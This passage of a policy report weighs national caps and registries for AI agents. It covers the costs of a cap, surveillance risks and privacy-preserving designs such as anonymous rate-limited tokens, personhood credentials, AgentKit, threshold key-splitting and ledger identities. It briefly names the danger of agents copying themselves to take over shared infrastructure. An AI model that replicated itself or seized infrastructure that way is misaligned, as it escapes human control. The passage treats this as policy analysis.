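*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, raises similar concerns from the perspective of organisations that deploy agents. An insurer can supervise its own claims agents, but once they deal with a garage's agents, problems can arise that neither company can fix alone. The report lists the lack of agent identity standards as one of the gaps in infrastructure. Problems between the two companies could arise even if each had only one agent, so they aren't evidence that there are too many agents.

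Unlike a cap, identifiers can do this job even when few agents are registered. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore a reason to make powerful agents traceable, but it doesn't strengthen the case for counting everyone's agents. Likewise, job displacement doesn't strengthen the case for traceability, because when an accountancy firm replaces its bookkeepers with agents, everyone already knows who did it.

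The number of agents does matter for one danger that Reid and colleagues list, that agents might copy themselves and take over shared infrastructure. Limiting how many copies each deployer may run, or how much of the infrastructure it may use, would address that danger more directly than a national cap on the total.

### A break-even rule

A cap is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it creates. Let *D* be the loss from displacement without a cap, and *a* the share of that loss the cap would avert. Let *p* be the added chance that someone seriously abuses the registry, *L* the loss if they do, and *C* the cost of running the scheme, including useful work that agents would have done without the cap. The registry is worth it if

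*a* × *D* > *p* × *L* + *C*.

All the numbers below are invented. They cover ten years in one country, in billions of dollars.

| | Mild displacement, effective cap | Severe displacement, leaky cap |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement loss without a cap | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share the cap averts | 20% | 5% |
| **Loss averted** | **100** | **50** |
| Added chance of serious abuse | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if abuse happens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
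| **Expected loss from abuse** | **50** | **50** |
| Running costs and lost work | 30 | 30 |
| **Net result** | **gain of 20** | **loss of 30** |

The loss from displacement is twice as large in the right-hand column, but the registry fails there because the cap averts so little of it. Firms might move the work to agents abroad, hide agents on their own machines or use fewer, more capable ones. If the cap averted 20% of the larger loss, the result would be a gain of 120. The difference in outcome between these two columns therefore depends on the share averted, *a*, which is the input with the least evidence because nobody has tried a cap. Better data on young workers would improve the estimate of *D* but barely improve the estimate of *a*.

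The chance of abuse matters nearly as much. In the left-hand column, the registry stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 7%. We can't work out from earlier registers whether the true figure is 3% or 15%, because nobody knows what share of them officials have abused. But only the risk that the registry adds should count. Governments can already cut people off from AI through the companies that supply it, as the order to Anthropic showed, and some of the risk would exist anyway if a country kept a smaller register to trace scams.

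Preventing agents from doing useful work could be expensive too. Hadfield and colleagues cite a McKinsey prediction that agents could create $2.9 trillion in economic value in the United States by 2030. If a cap prevented 1% of that, it would cost $29 billion, not counting the expense of running the registry. The prediction may be far too high, but supporters of a cap can't easily dismiss it, because they also assume that agents will be very useful when they warn of mass displacement.

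The rule also needs a comparison between a cap and other policies. Suppose a tax on AI use, with the money going to displaced workers, would avert 15% of the loss in the left-hand column. Adding a cap that raised this to 20% would avert only another 25, against expected costs of 80. The paper on token taxes proposes such a tax on the units of text that models process. Providers could meter those units without recording what anyone's agents were for, though people who run models on their own hardware might escape the tax.

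Adding up losses in dollars hides who bears them. A thousand graduates might lose a few years of good wages while 240 tenants lose their homes, and the total doesn't show whether it is fair to protect one group by letting the other be harmed. Permanent losses are also counted as temporary unless someone assigns a dollar value to their permanence.

### Which mistake is easier to undo

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back. People can recover from delegating too much as long as they keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

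Much displacement looks recoverable by that standard. A firm that regrets replacing its bookkeepers can advertise for new ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related case for waiting, since a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month, so a government needn't wait years to learn whether the gap has spread to older workers.

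Skills are harder to recover. If firms hired no junior accountants for five years, then ten years after hiring resumed there would be almost nobody with 10 to 15 years' experience, whatever the government had decided in the meantime. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that experienced workers did well in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice, and juniors need to grow into those jobs. Power may be even harder to recover, because people who wait until nobody needs their work may have little left to bargain with.

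Some harms from a registry are just as hard to undo. Parliament can repeal a registration law quickly, but it can't retrieve copies of the records that other agencies have already made. If a tenant misses an eviction deadline because her agent was suspended, she loses her home even if the agent is running again the next day.

A registry could also outlast its purpose. Jedlička describes how sunk costs and shared routines make technical choices hard to reverse, as with the width of Britain's railway tracks, which Parliament settled in 1846. Once banks and tax offices had built their systems around agent registration, removing it would cost money even if displacement never happened. If people could sell places for agents under a cap, those who had paid a high price would lobby against raising it. New York limited its taxi licences in 1937 and issued almost no more for about 60 years, and by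 2014 a licence could sell for around $1 million.

A law that expired unless parliament renewed it would help with the routines and the lobbying, but not with the copied records. Measuring displacement first therefore has some value, provided the government protects the training of juniors while it waits.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The best-known argument for accepting surveillance to avert disaster is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but one day someone might draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials, a few people among billions would have used it.

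A society in that position might survive only by preventing nearly every attempt. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software and officials watch for forbidden activity. He acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant, but argues that some possible technologies would leave only terrible alternatives. He doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball.

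Displacement is closer to the case in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis in which very many people each do something slightly harmful, such as burning coal, than to the case of the homemade bomb. If one unregistered bomb-maker could destroy a city, it might be worth watching a million innocent people to find him, but one unregistered bookkeeping agent does hardly any harm. A government can discourage coal burning by taxing coal where companies sell it, without knowing who heats which room. So even someone who accepts the hypothesis has little reason to conclude that a registrar must see each household's agents.

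The economist Bryan Caplan had already described the opposite danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past dictatorships ended partly because leaders died, rivals plotted and foreign countries offered an example of something better. Caplan argued that better surveillance and a world government could prevent such endings, so a totalitarian state might last for a very long time. The break-even rule then compares this danger with a permanent loss of human influence, and both are huge losses with small, unknown probabilities. Doubling the estimate of either probability can reverse the answer, which is a reason to look for measures that reduce one danger without adding to the other.

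David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) adds that a civilisation could become vulnerable through its own complexity, without anyone inventing a terrible weapon. A compulsory registry could increase that fragility. If every bank, clinic and tax office checked agents against it, a one-hour fault in the registry could stop all of their agents at once.

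## Counting agents without naming their owners

A registry that enforced a cap without learning what anyone's agents did would lower the abuse risk used in the break-even rule and could still limit displacement. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on the similar problem of checking that people are entitled to something without identifying them. Some of their methods can also limit how often each person uses the entitlement. But these methods count uses of a credential, not agents, and someone must ensure that each person enrols only once.

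### Proving something without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, Saavedra Martinez (2026) gives the example of a person proving she is over 18 without revealing her birth date.

A game with two balls shows how this is possible. Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know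 which ball is red.

Ben can't use a record of the game to convince anyone else, because he could have written out 20 correct answers by himself. Cryptographers define zero knowledge in much the same way. If the person checking a proof could have on their own produced a convincing record of the exchange, they learned nothing from it except that the statement is true. Computers use large numbers instead of balls and a random challenge instead of Ben's swap.

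### From a signature to an anonymous credential

An ordinary digital credential contains a signature, a number that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check. If the plumber's agent shows the same signature to a bank and a clinic, the bank and clinic can compare numbers and tell that they have the same customer.

With an anonymous credential, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the issuer's signature without revealing the signature itself. Each proof looks different. To keep the issuer from recognising the credential later, the holder first seals her secret numbers in the digital equivalent of a closed envelope, which the issuer signs without seeing what is inside.

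This creates a new problem, because software is easy to copy. If nobody can tell whether two uses of a credential came from one person or two, one holder can share hers with everyone. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a computer game that a million people could play on one licence. The paper also aims to let cars report icy roads without revealing where they have been, while limiting how many false reports a hacked car can send.

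### Four tokens an hour

Their solution gives each holder a fixed number of tokens, *n*, in each period. Suppose the plumber gets four an hour. She enrols once under her own name and receives a "dispenser", which contains her secret key, a secret random number called a seed, and the issuer's signature on both. She and the issuer each contribute to the seed, but only she learns the result. The dispenser then makes four new tokens every hour, so she never has to go back to the issuer for more.

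To use a token, her agent sends a checkpoint a serial number, a tag and a zero-knowledge proof. The agent computes the serial number from the seed, the hour and the token's position, which runs from 0 to 3. The serial number looks random to anyone without the seed, but the same inputs always produce the same number. The tag combines the plumber's identity with a random number that the checkpoint has just chosen. The proof shows that the agent computed both the serial number and the tag correctly from a signed dispenser, and that the position is between 0 and 3.

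In symbols, let *f* be the function that uses the seed, *t* the hour, *i* the token's position, *pk* the plumber's public key (the one the issuer has on record for her) and *R* the checkpoint's random number. Then

serial number = *f*(0, *t*, *i*), and tag = *pk* × *f*(1, *t*, *i*)ᴿ.

Only four serial numbers can pass the check in any hour. If the plumber's agents try to use five tokens, two must share a serial number. Anyone who compares the records will notice the repeat and can work out her public key from the two tags.

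### How two uses reveal the holder

An example with small numbers shows why one tag reveals nothing but two tags from the same token reveal the holder. Suppose the plumber's secret is 7. Each token hides a straight line that starts from that secret, and this token's line is *y* = 7 + 5*x*. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder.

A bank picks *x* = 2, and the agent answers with 7 + 10 = 17. The bank now knows that the line passes through (2, 17), but not its slope. A secret of 0 with a slope of 20 would give the same answer, because 40 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. So would a secret of 1 with a slope of 8. Each of the 23 possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, so the bank has learned nothing about which secret is correct.

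Now a copy of the agent uses the same token at a shop, which picks *x* = 4. The answer is 7 + 20 = 27, or 4 modulo 23. Between the two points, *x* rises by 2 and *y* changes by 4 − 17 = −13, or 10 modulo 23. The slope is therefore 10 ÷ 2 = 5, and the secret is 17 − (5 × 2) = 7.

Honest use stays hidden because each token has its own slope. Suppose the plumber's next token uses the line *y* = 7 + 9*x*, and a clinic picks *x* = 3. The answer is 34, or 11 modulo 23. Drawing a line through the bank's point and the clinic's point would give a secret of 6, which is wrong. The tokens would also have different serial numbers, so nobody would have a reason to combine the two points.

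The real scheme uses numbers too large to guess and hides the line in exponents. Using a token twice therefore reveals the holder's public key but not her secret key, and the issuer can match the public key to a name. The protection depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so someone who kept today's tokens might be able to identify their holders later.

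### Mistakes and stolen tokens

Checkpoints have to pool their records to catch copies, as they do with ordinary credentials. But here the shared database holds numbers that look random, and even if the issuer and the checkpoints combine what they know, they can't tell which numbers belong to the same person unless she goes over her limit.

If checkpoints send in their records for comparison only at midnight, the plumber could run 400 agents all day before the registrar found out. The risk of exposure might deter her, but it wouldn't deter someone using a stolen dispenser, because the comparison would reveal the victim's identity instead of the thief's.

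An honest holder can also exceed the limit by accident. If her laptop crashes and she restores yesterday's backup, the agent may lose its record of which tokens it has used and reuse some. Camenisch and colleagues offer an extension that allows a set number of repeats in a given period, such as a year. The repeats can be linked to each other under a pseudonym, but they reveal the holder's identity only if she exceeds that number.

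Another extension is much harsher, because it lets the registrar compute the serial numbers of every token from a person's dispensers, past and future, once that person has broken the limit. One mistake by a tenant's agent could expose months of contact with a housing lawyer. The basic scheme doesn't guarantee protection against false accusations, but a separate extension does. It lets the issuer and checkpoints prove to outsiders that a holder reused a token, and nobody can fake that proof against a holder who didn't.

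### How much computing it takes

Camenisch and colleagues count exponentiations (raising a large number to a large power) and don't report measured times. Enrolling takes the holder three exponentiations. Showing a token takes the holder 35 and the checkpoint 20. If each holder gets only one token per period, those counts fall to 13 and 8.

An earlier scheme that allowed one token per period required the holder to compute 57 + 68*k* exponentiations. A cheat had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of getting through. Reducing that chance to about one in a million takes *k* = 20, or 1,417 exponentiations. The newer scheme needs about a hundredth as many.

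If one exponentiation takes a millisecond, the holder needs 35 milliseconds and the checkpoint 20. Checking 200 million tokens a day would then occupy about 46 processors full-time, which a government could easily afford. The delay would matter mainly for very short-lived agents, since an agent that runs for a tenth of a second would spend more than half that time passing one checkpoint.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a related system called Privacy Pass. Its drafts on anonymous rate-limited credentials describe a credential that someone can use a set number of times without anyone linking the uses. Going over the limit produces a repeated tag, so a website can refuse the extra request without learning who sent it. A person who exceeds the limit because of a faulty backup therefore stays anonymous, but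 the limit holds only if the website checks tags as they arrive. If every website counts separately, a holder can use her full allowance at each one.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to show a website that they are human without saying who they are. Its 32 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. The paper defines a personhood credential as one that each issuer gives a person at most once and that lets the holder use a different pseudonym at each service. The services and the issuer can't match these pseudonyms to one another, even if they cooperate.

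The credentials rely on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography. A state could, for example, offer one to everyone with a tax number without being able to trace how people used it. Holders would have to renew their credentials or verify themselves again from time to time, to discourage selling and theft.

A service could use the credentials to limit the number of agents per pseudonym. The housing office might accept bookings from no more than five, which would stop a landlord's thousand agents from taking every appointment. If the landlord broke the rules, the office could ban his pseudonym without knowing his name, and he couldn't return under a new one from the same issuer.

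Per-service limits don't add up to a national cap. A person allowed five agents at each of 200 services could run 1,000. The services can't count her total because they can't tell that her 200 pseudonyms belong to one person. If she used the same pseudonym everywhere, they could count her agents, but they could also track her across services. The tokens in *How to Win the Clone Wars* avoid this tradeoff because each holder has one allowance across all checkpoints, and nobody can link her uses.

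Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that no single one has too much power. But the limit is one credential per person per issuer, so someone with credentials from three issuers could run 15 agents at the housing office instead of five, unless the issuers compared their lists.

### World's toolkit for agents

World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, built its identity system by offering cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets verified people pass their status on to AI agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). World calls the result a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The agent can prove that it is backed by a unique person without revealing who that is.

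In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer at the World Foundation explains the purpose of a per-person limit. Agents that can pay for things themselves could buy up scarce goods such as event tickets, and charging for access doesn't make the outcome fair. The limit prevents someone from getting more tickets by starting more agents.

Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes such a limit in practice. Exa sells web searches to software and gives each verified person 100 free searches a month, shared among all of that person's agents, so someone with fifty agents gets no more than someone with one. The agent signs a challenge with the key to its digital wallet. Exa then looks up the wallet in AgentBook, a list that World keeps on a blockchain (a public ledger), and gets back an anonymous identifier for the owner.

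Unregistered agents can still use Exa at the normal price, which registered agents also pay once their owner has used up the free searches. Exa therefore limits each person's free searches, but anyone can run as many agents as they can pay for. In other setups, registered agents get a discount, according to instructions from World (formerly Worldcoin).

AgentKit also seems to offer weaker privacy than personhood credentials. An owner registers each wallet once for all services, so two services that look up the same wallet would apparently get the same identifier and could match their records. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, points out that one wallet can both pay for sessions and prove that a human is behind the agent. That is convenient, but anyone can see payments on a public ledger. A shop that learned the wallet owner's name from a delivery address could look up what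 else that wallet had paid for.

A service's confidence that each owner is a different person depends on how people enrolled. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World ID offers three levels of verification: a selfie, an official identity document, or an in-person iris scan. Each company chooses the level it requires. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can already fake a selfie with a matching driving licence, so a per-person limit is less reliable at the lower levels.

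### A public list that uses zero-knowledge proofs

A design can use zero-knowledge proofs and still reveal a lot. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BAID, a system in which an agent proves that it is running the program its owner registered. The owner can verify her identity without publishing personal details. But BAID uses a blockchain to record which agents belong to which user, and anyone can look up those records.

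Anyone could therefore see that one unnamed user owns four agents. If a shop learned her name through one of them, it would also know who owned the other three. This serves the system's purpose of making owners answerable for what their agents do, but it is close to the public list that would probably fail in a European court.

BAID wouldn't give an accurate count of running agents either. It identifies an agent by a fingerprint of its program, so a thousand identical copies could share one entry. Lin and colleagues report that checking a proof takes milliseconds, but that excludes the time to produce it, which is usually much longer for a proof about a whole program.

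### Pseudonyms that a registry can trace

The proposal that Hadfield and colleagues published in August 2026 is better suited to investigating harm. Each agent registers with a third party and links itself to the person or company it acts for. It then shows a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which is different for each business it deals with. The plumber's agent might be K71 to her bank and Q20 to a parts supplier. The two businesses can't match the identifiers, but the registry can trace both to the plumber.

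A business can ask the registry for parts of an agent's profile. The profile could list the agent's underlying model, the tests it has passed, who it acts for, what it has permission to do and, in some fields, its goals. A bank asked to transfer a large sum might want proof of permission, while a shop selling screws might ask for nothing. A neutral third party could hold sensitive information in escrow, including the link between an identifier and a name, and disclose it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

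Hadfield and colleagues make the checks "optional and tiered", and a business may ignore identity. This keeps daily life simple and makes the proposal possible without new laws. It also means the registry can be used to trace agents but not to limit their number, because an unregistered agent can still deal with any business that doesn't ask for identification. If the checks were compulsory, those businesses would have to turn unregistered agents away, but the registrar would still have to count running copies to enforce a limit.

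The registry could also learn which organizations agents deal with. If a cancer clinic looks up an agent's profile, the registry learns that the agent's owner has dealings with the clinic. The agent could instead carry a copy of its profile signed by the registry, so the clinic wouldn't have to look it up. But the clinic would then need another way to check whether the registry had withdrawn the profile since signing it.

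The same article suggests "model deployment cards", regular reports from AI companies on how people use their models. If the reports included the average number of running instances, a government could estimate how many agents those companies run without collecting anyone's name. It could then judge whether a cap was needed. Publishing the total wouldn't stop anyone from starting another agent, however.

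### Why counting tokens is different from counting agents

Even the strongest of these designs limits only how often a person can use a credential in a given period. If the plumber has 160 tokens a day, she could run four agents that each pass 40 checkpoints, or 160 agents that each pass one. The token limit therefore caps the total number of checkpoints her agents can pass, but it is a poor measure of how many agents she has.

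A registrar could get closer to a count by requiring every agent to redeem a token every ten minutes for a pass that lasts ten minutes. The number of tokens redeemed in each period would then equal the number of agents with passes. But websites could recognise the pass and follow the agent for those ten minutes. Copies of an agent could also share a pass, so the registrar would again have to compare records from different websites.

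Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that nobody can make sure an agent is the only copy without tying it to hardware. A chip that refuses to release its secret key would stop people from copying the key, but a thousand copies of the agent could still send their requests through the same chip. Many organisations don't try to tell their agents apart. The paper cites figures showing that 45.6% run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity.

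Agents that never present a token remain invisible, like those the accountancy firm runs on its own machines. Cryptography can't find the agents of people who don't register, though it can make registration safer and so perhaps persuade more people to register.

### Enrolling each person once

Even if tokens are anonymous, the issuer needs a list of everyone who has a token dispenser so that it can give each person only one, whether it recognises them by tax number or by iris. The list doesn't show what anyone's agents do. It would show who uses agents if people had to apply for a dispenser, but would reveal little more than an electoral roll if the government gave one to every adult automatically.

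The issuer can also refuse to enrol someone, and cryptography cannot help that person. The issuer might also exclude people without identity documents by accident.

Anonymity also makes it easier for the issuer to cheat. The guarantee that nobody can exceed the limit holds only if the issuer is honest, since it could secretly give itself dispensers for people who don't exist. Suppose a million adults get five tokens an hour each, but together use only 2 million of the 5 million. The issuer could use another 3 million for its own agents without pushing the total above the expected maximum. Nobody could trace those tokens, for the same reason that nobody can trace the plumber's. A government that issued the tokens could therefore secretly exempt its own agents from the cap.

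### Renting out tokens

People could rent out spare tokens, just as they could rent out places under an ordinary quota. A holder wouldn't have to hand over her secret key, because software on her phone could produce a token whenever a customer's agent needed one. The landlord's company could then collect tokens from hundreds of people who rarely use agents, and checkpoints couldn't detect this, because every token would be genuine.

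Adler and colleagues propose regular re-authentication to make such transfers harder. It would work well against theft, because a thief can't turn up in the victim's place, but less well against renting, because the holder is paid and so has a reason to turn up.

An ordinary registrar could check whose work each agent was doing, but one using anonymous tokens couldn't, even with a judge's permission. Stronger privacy therefore makes it easier for people to trade their allowances under a per-person limit, which favours those who can pay. This is less of a problem for limits at a single service, such as one ticket per person, if the service can also check who turns up at the door.

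### What timing gives away

Camenisch and colleagues promise that tokens reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn from "side information", which can be a lot. The bank and the tax office both know the plumber's name from her account and her tax return, so they can compare records by name whatever tokens her agents use. Her network address may also identify her.

The agent and the checkpoint have to agree on the current period. If one person's clock is always a little off, a checkpoint could use the error to link her tokens. The paper recommends not using tokens when one period is changing to the next.

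An observer can learn more from patterns over several days. Suppose 1,000 households use agents, each in a random 10% of hours, and a network company can see which are online. An observer with this data wants to know which household contacts the tenants' association under a certain pseudonym, and sees that it did so in three different hours. About 100 of the other 999 households were also online in the first of those hours, about ten in the first two, and about one in all three. The observer has narrowed the search to about two households without breaking any cryptography.

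Real households keep more regular hours, so the search would usually take longer. Agents could also wait a random time before contacting a checkpoint, or send their traffic through a service that mixes it with other users' traffic. An hour's delay is fine for an agent sorting receipts, but not for one booking a scarce appointment.

### The rent strike with anonymous tokens

During the rent strike, the registrar found the 240 households, including those that had told nobody they were on strike, by looking up which agents had contacted the tenants' association. With anonymous tokens, the same search would return a list of random-looking numbers, and the registrar couldn't tell which households were on strike.

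The registrar could still act against people it knew by name. Camenisch and colleagues describe an optional way to revoke dispensers, using information that the issuer stores when a person enrols. The landlord could give the registrar the names of all 300 tenants, and the registrar could revoke every household's dispenser, including those of the 60 still paying rent. That would be much harder to defend as a review of suspicious agents. The tokens would protect the tenants by preventing the registrar from singling out the strikers, but a registrar that didn't care about the other 60 could still break the strike.

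Escrow would remove even that protection if it were easy to open. In the basic token scheme, only people who exceed the limit lose their anonymity, but an escrow keeper can identify anyone, so holders depend on the keeper to refuse improper requests. Who should hold the keys is therefore more a political question than a technical one. Adding escrow to the token scheme would take only a few more exponentiations per use. A government could start with anonymous tokens and add a way to identify their holders later.

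The table assumes that the cryptography works and that nobody uses timing or other side information.

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Who can still identify a holder | Can it enforce a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from Camenisch and colleagues | Who used a token, and which uses belong to the same person | Checkpoints and the issuer, even together | Anyone with the records and the enrolment list, but only if the holder goes over the limit | On uses per period, if every checkpoint demands a token and the issuer is honest; not on running agents |
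| The same tokens with an escrow keeper | The same | Everyone except the keeper | The keeper, at any time | The same as without a keeper |
| Privacy Pass drafts | Which uses belong to the same person | Websites and the issuer | Nobody, even if the holder goes over the limit | No, if each website counts separately |
| Personhood credentials from Adler and colleagues | The holder's name, and which pseudonyms are hers | Services and the issuer, even together | Nobody through the credential | No; each service can set its own limit |
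| World's AgentKit | The owner's name | Services that check the agent | Possibly anyone who connects a wallet to a name | No; as Exa uses it, unregistered agents pay instead |
| BAID from Lin and colleagues | The owner's personal details | The public, which can still see which agents share an owner | Anyone who learns the owner's name through one agent | No; identical copies could share an entry |
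| Pairwise identifiers from Hadfield and colleagues | The owner's name, and which identifiers are hers | Businesses that deal with the agent | The registry or escrow keeper, through legal process | No; checks are optional |

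## Splitting the registrar's power, or counting chips instead

Even with anonymous tokens, somebody decides who may enrol, and somebody may hold the list that links numbers to names. A government could divide those powers among several bodies so that no official could use them alone. Or it could limit the chips that agents run on instead of registering the agents, since nobody can copy a chip the way they copy software.

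### Several registrars instead of one

Competing registrars would protect people mainly by letting them switch registrars. Suppose five registrars each enrol 48 of the 240 households in the rent strike. If the landlord complains to one, that registrar has the names of only its own 48 households and can suspend only those, and they can apply to the other four.

This works only if checkpoints accept all five registrars. If the tax office recognises only one, the other four are not much use to anyone who has to file a return. The registrars might also share lists of suspended holders, and then all five would honour a suspension by any one of them.

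A cap on registrations forces separate registrars to coordinate. They can add up their totals without exchanging names, but to stop one person from collecting quotas from several registrars, they have to compare their lists. That recreates a national list unless they use cryptography to find duplicates. Somebody also has to decide how many places under the cap each registrar gets. A registrar that earns a fee for each entry has a reason not to look closely at who is applying.

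Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, argues for institutions that list trustworthy agents, because filters can't catch all the harmful ones. He cites findings that 12–20% of the add-ons in repositories for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar tools were malicious. Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which already keeps a registry of services that handle people's data, and he thinks agents need something similar. But checkpoints that rely on a list of trusted agents block every agent that nobody has examined, including harmless ones. If several organisations kept such lists, a small developer rejected by one could at least try another.

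### Three keys out of five

Splitting a key protects names against a single dishonest keeper. The registrar encrypts the list that links numbers to names, and five bodies each hold a share of the key. They might be a court, the data protection regulator, an ombudsman, the registrar and a civil liberties group. Any three together can release a name, but two can't learn anything.

The method extends the trick with straight lines that exposes people who reuse a token. Two points fix a straight line, but a curve with an *x*² term needs three. Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², again keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The five bodies get the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 11, 5 and 3. If the first three cooperate, they can calculate

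(3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 11 = −16, which is 7 modulo 23.

Two bodies on their own can't rule out any of the 23 possible keys, for the same reason that a single use of a token reveals nothing about its holder.

Each body can use its share of the key to partly decrypt a single entry, and combining three partial results reveals that one name. The bodies should never put the key itself together, because anyone who saw it could read every name on the list.

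Suppose each of the five bodies has a 10% chance of approving an improper request for a name. If they decide independently, three or more will approve it only about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single keeper. Requiring all five would reduce this to 1 in 100,000, but then one slow office could block a fraud investigation. If each body has a 90% chance of answering a proper request in time, at least three will do so 99% of the time, but all five will only 59% of the time.

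These figures collapse if the five bodies aren't independent. A minister who appoints the heads of three of them effectively has the key.

Splitting the key wouldn't have saved the rent strike either, because the registrar can suspend agents without knowing anyone's name. But checkpoints could also ignore any suspension that lacks three signatures. Since a scam can do a lot of damage while three bodies confer, the law might let one body suspend an agent for a single, non-renewable day and require three for anything longer. The tenants would then have lost one day instead of 21 and had about 13 days left to answer their eviction notices.

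### Letting people see who looked

Estonia's state portal has a data tracker that shows people which institutions have looked up their records. According to ERR News' *Justice ministry changes data privacy law after misuse scandals*, the tracker covered only 16 databases in August 2025 because joining was optional for state institutions. The ministry estimated that more than 300 could be connected within a year. If about 300 databases should have been included, the tracker covered roughly 5% of them, so someone who found no lookups there could conclude very little about whether their records had been viewed.

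The ministry wanted to change the rules after the office of the Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews how the state treats people, reported that agencies had access to more private data than the law allowed. These agencies included the police and the Financial Intelligence Unit, for which the finance ministry wanted to pool 11 registers. This is good evidence that an access log alone isn't enough, since an outside supervisor reported the problem.

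The ministry's first draft covered the enforcement register, through which the police, bailiffs and two security services request people's bank details. It kept an exception for activities under the law that governs the security services, so those two services could remain invisible. The cabinet has since moved to require the tracker more widely.

An agent registry with such a tracker could have warned the tenants that someone was looking into their association, but only if a search that returned 240 households left an entry in all 240 logs, not just in the association's. Investigators pursuing a scammer would reasonably want to delay the notice, and a registrar could misuse the same delay. An official who copied the list could also consult the copy repeatedly without being logged.

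### Ledgers with no registrar

Some developers would rather have no registrar, so they put agents' identifiers on a public ledger. Nobody could refuse the tenants' association an entry on such a ledger because, as Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*, anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can create an identity there without a government's approval.

One example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum ledger. It gives each agent a token that points to a file describing the agent, and keeps separate records of clients' feedback and of checks on agents' work.

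In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a related system. An agent's owner creates two key pairs, one for managing the agent's entry and one for the agent's daily use, and registers the agent on the ledger. Issuers then test the owner's claims about the agent, such as which model it runs on and which tools it can use, and sign credentials for the claims that pass. To check the agent, a second agent sends it a random number. The first agent signs a reply containing that number and its credentials, and the second verifies the signature with the first agent's public key, which it looks up on the ledger.

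The second agent can also check whether the first is currently working properly, for example by asking it for a summary of a short text and the text's digital fingerprint. The two agents can compare fingerprints of their conversation so far to check that neither has lost part of it.

Xu and colleagues registered agents 100 times on a test version of Ethereum. Each registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the real network. They then ran the full check with between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once. A check took about 13.5 seconds, and the system completed 0.07 checks a second with one pair and 3.25 with 50 pairs.

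The throughput rose mainly because more pairs were working at the same time. The tests stopped before the system slowed down, so they don't show how much it can handle. At 200 million checks a day, the system would handle about 2,300 a second. If each took 13.5 seconds, about 31,000 pairs would be mid-check at any moment, over 600 times as many as in the largest test.

Cost is a bigger obstacle to registering every running copy. Registering 7.2 billion one-minute agents a day at $0.88 each would cost $6.3 billion a day. Owners would instead register one long-lived identity and run many copies under it, so the ledger would not show how many agents were running.

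### Why a ledger can mean more surveillance

The landlord in the rent strike had to persuade the registrar of an ordinary registry to look up the association's contacts, but with a public ledger he can start looking himself. An AgentDID entry shows the agent's public keys and can include the address where it receives messages. If the plumber registers several agents from one wallet, anyone can see that they belong together, as with BAID. Under ERC-8004, the feedback record also shows which wallet commented on which agent, so tenants who rated the association's agent would appear on a public list.

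AgentDID limits what the ledger reveals. Agents show their credentials only to whoever checks them, and a check reads the ledger without writing to it. But an agent that reads the ledger through a company's server reveals to that company whom it is dealing with. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks can expose sensitive patterns in agents' behavior, and they leave privacy to future work.

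Entries in a public ledger are also hard to remove, because its history is stored on computers all over the world. A government that regrets creating an ordinary register can at least delete its own copy.

Removing the registrar also doesn't remove the power it held. An agent using AgentDID accepts credentials only from issuers on its trusted list. If most businesses adopt the same list, whoever compiles it can shut an agent out of most of the economy by dropping the issuer that vouched for it, even though the agent would still have its entry on the ledger.

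### Fake and duplicate entries

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of ledger entries that are fakes or duplicates, but researchers who design these systems treat such entries as a serious threat. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost, then use a swarm of them to manipulate markets or escape a bad reputation. At AgentDID's prices, a thousand identities would cost $880.

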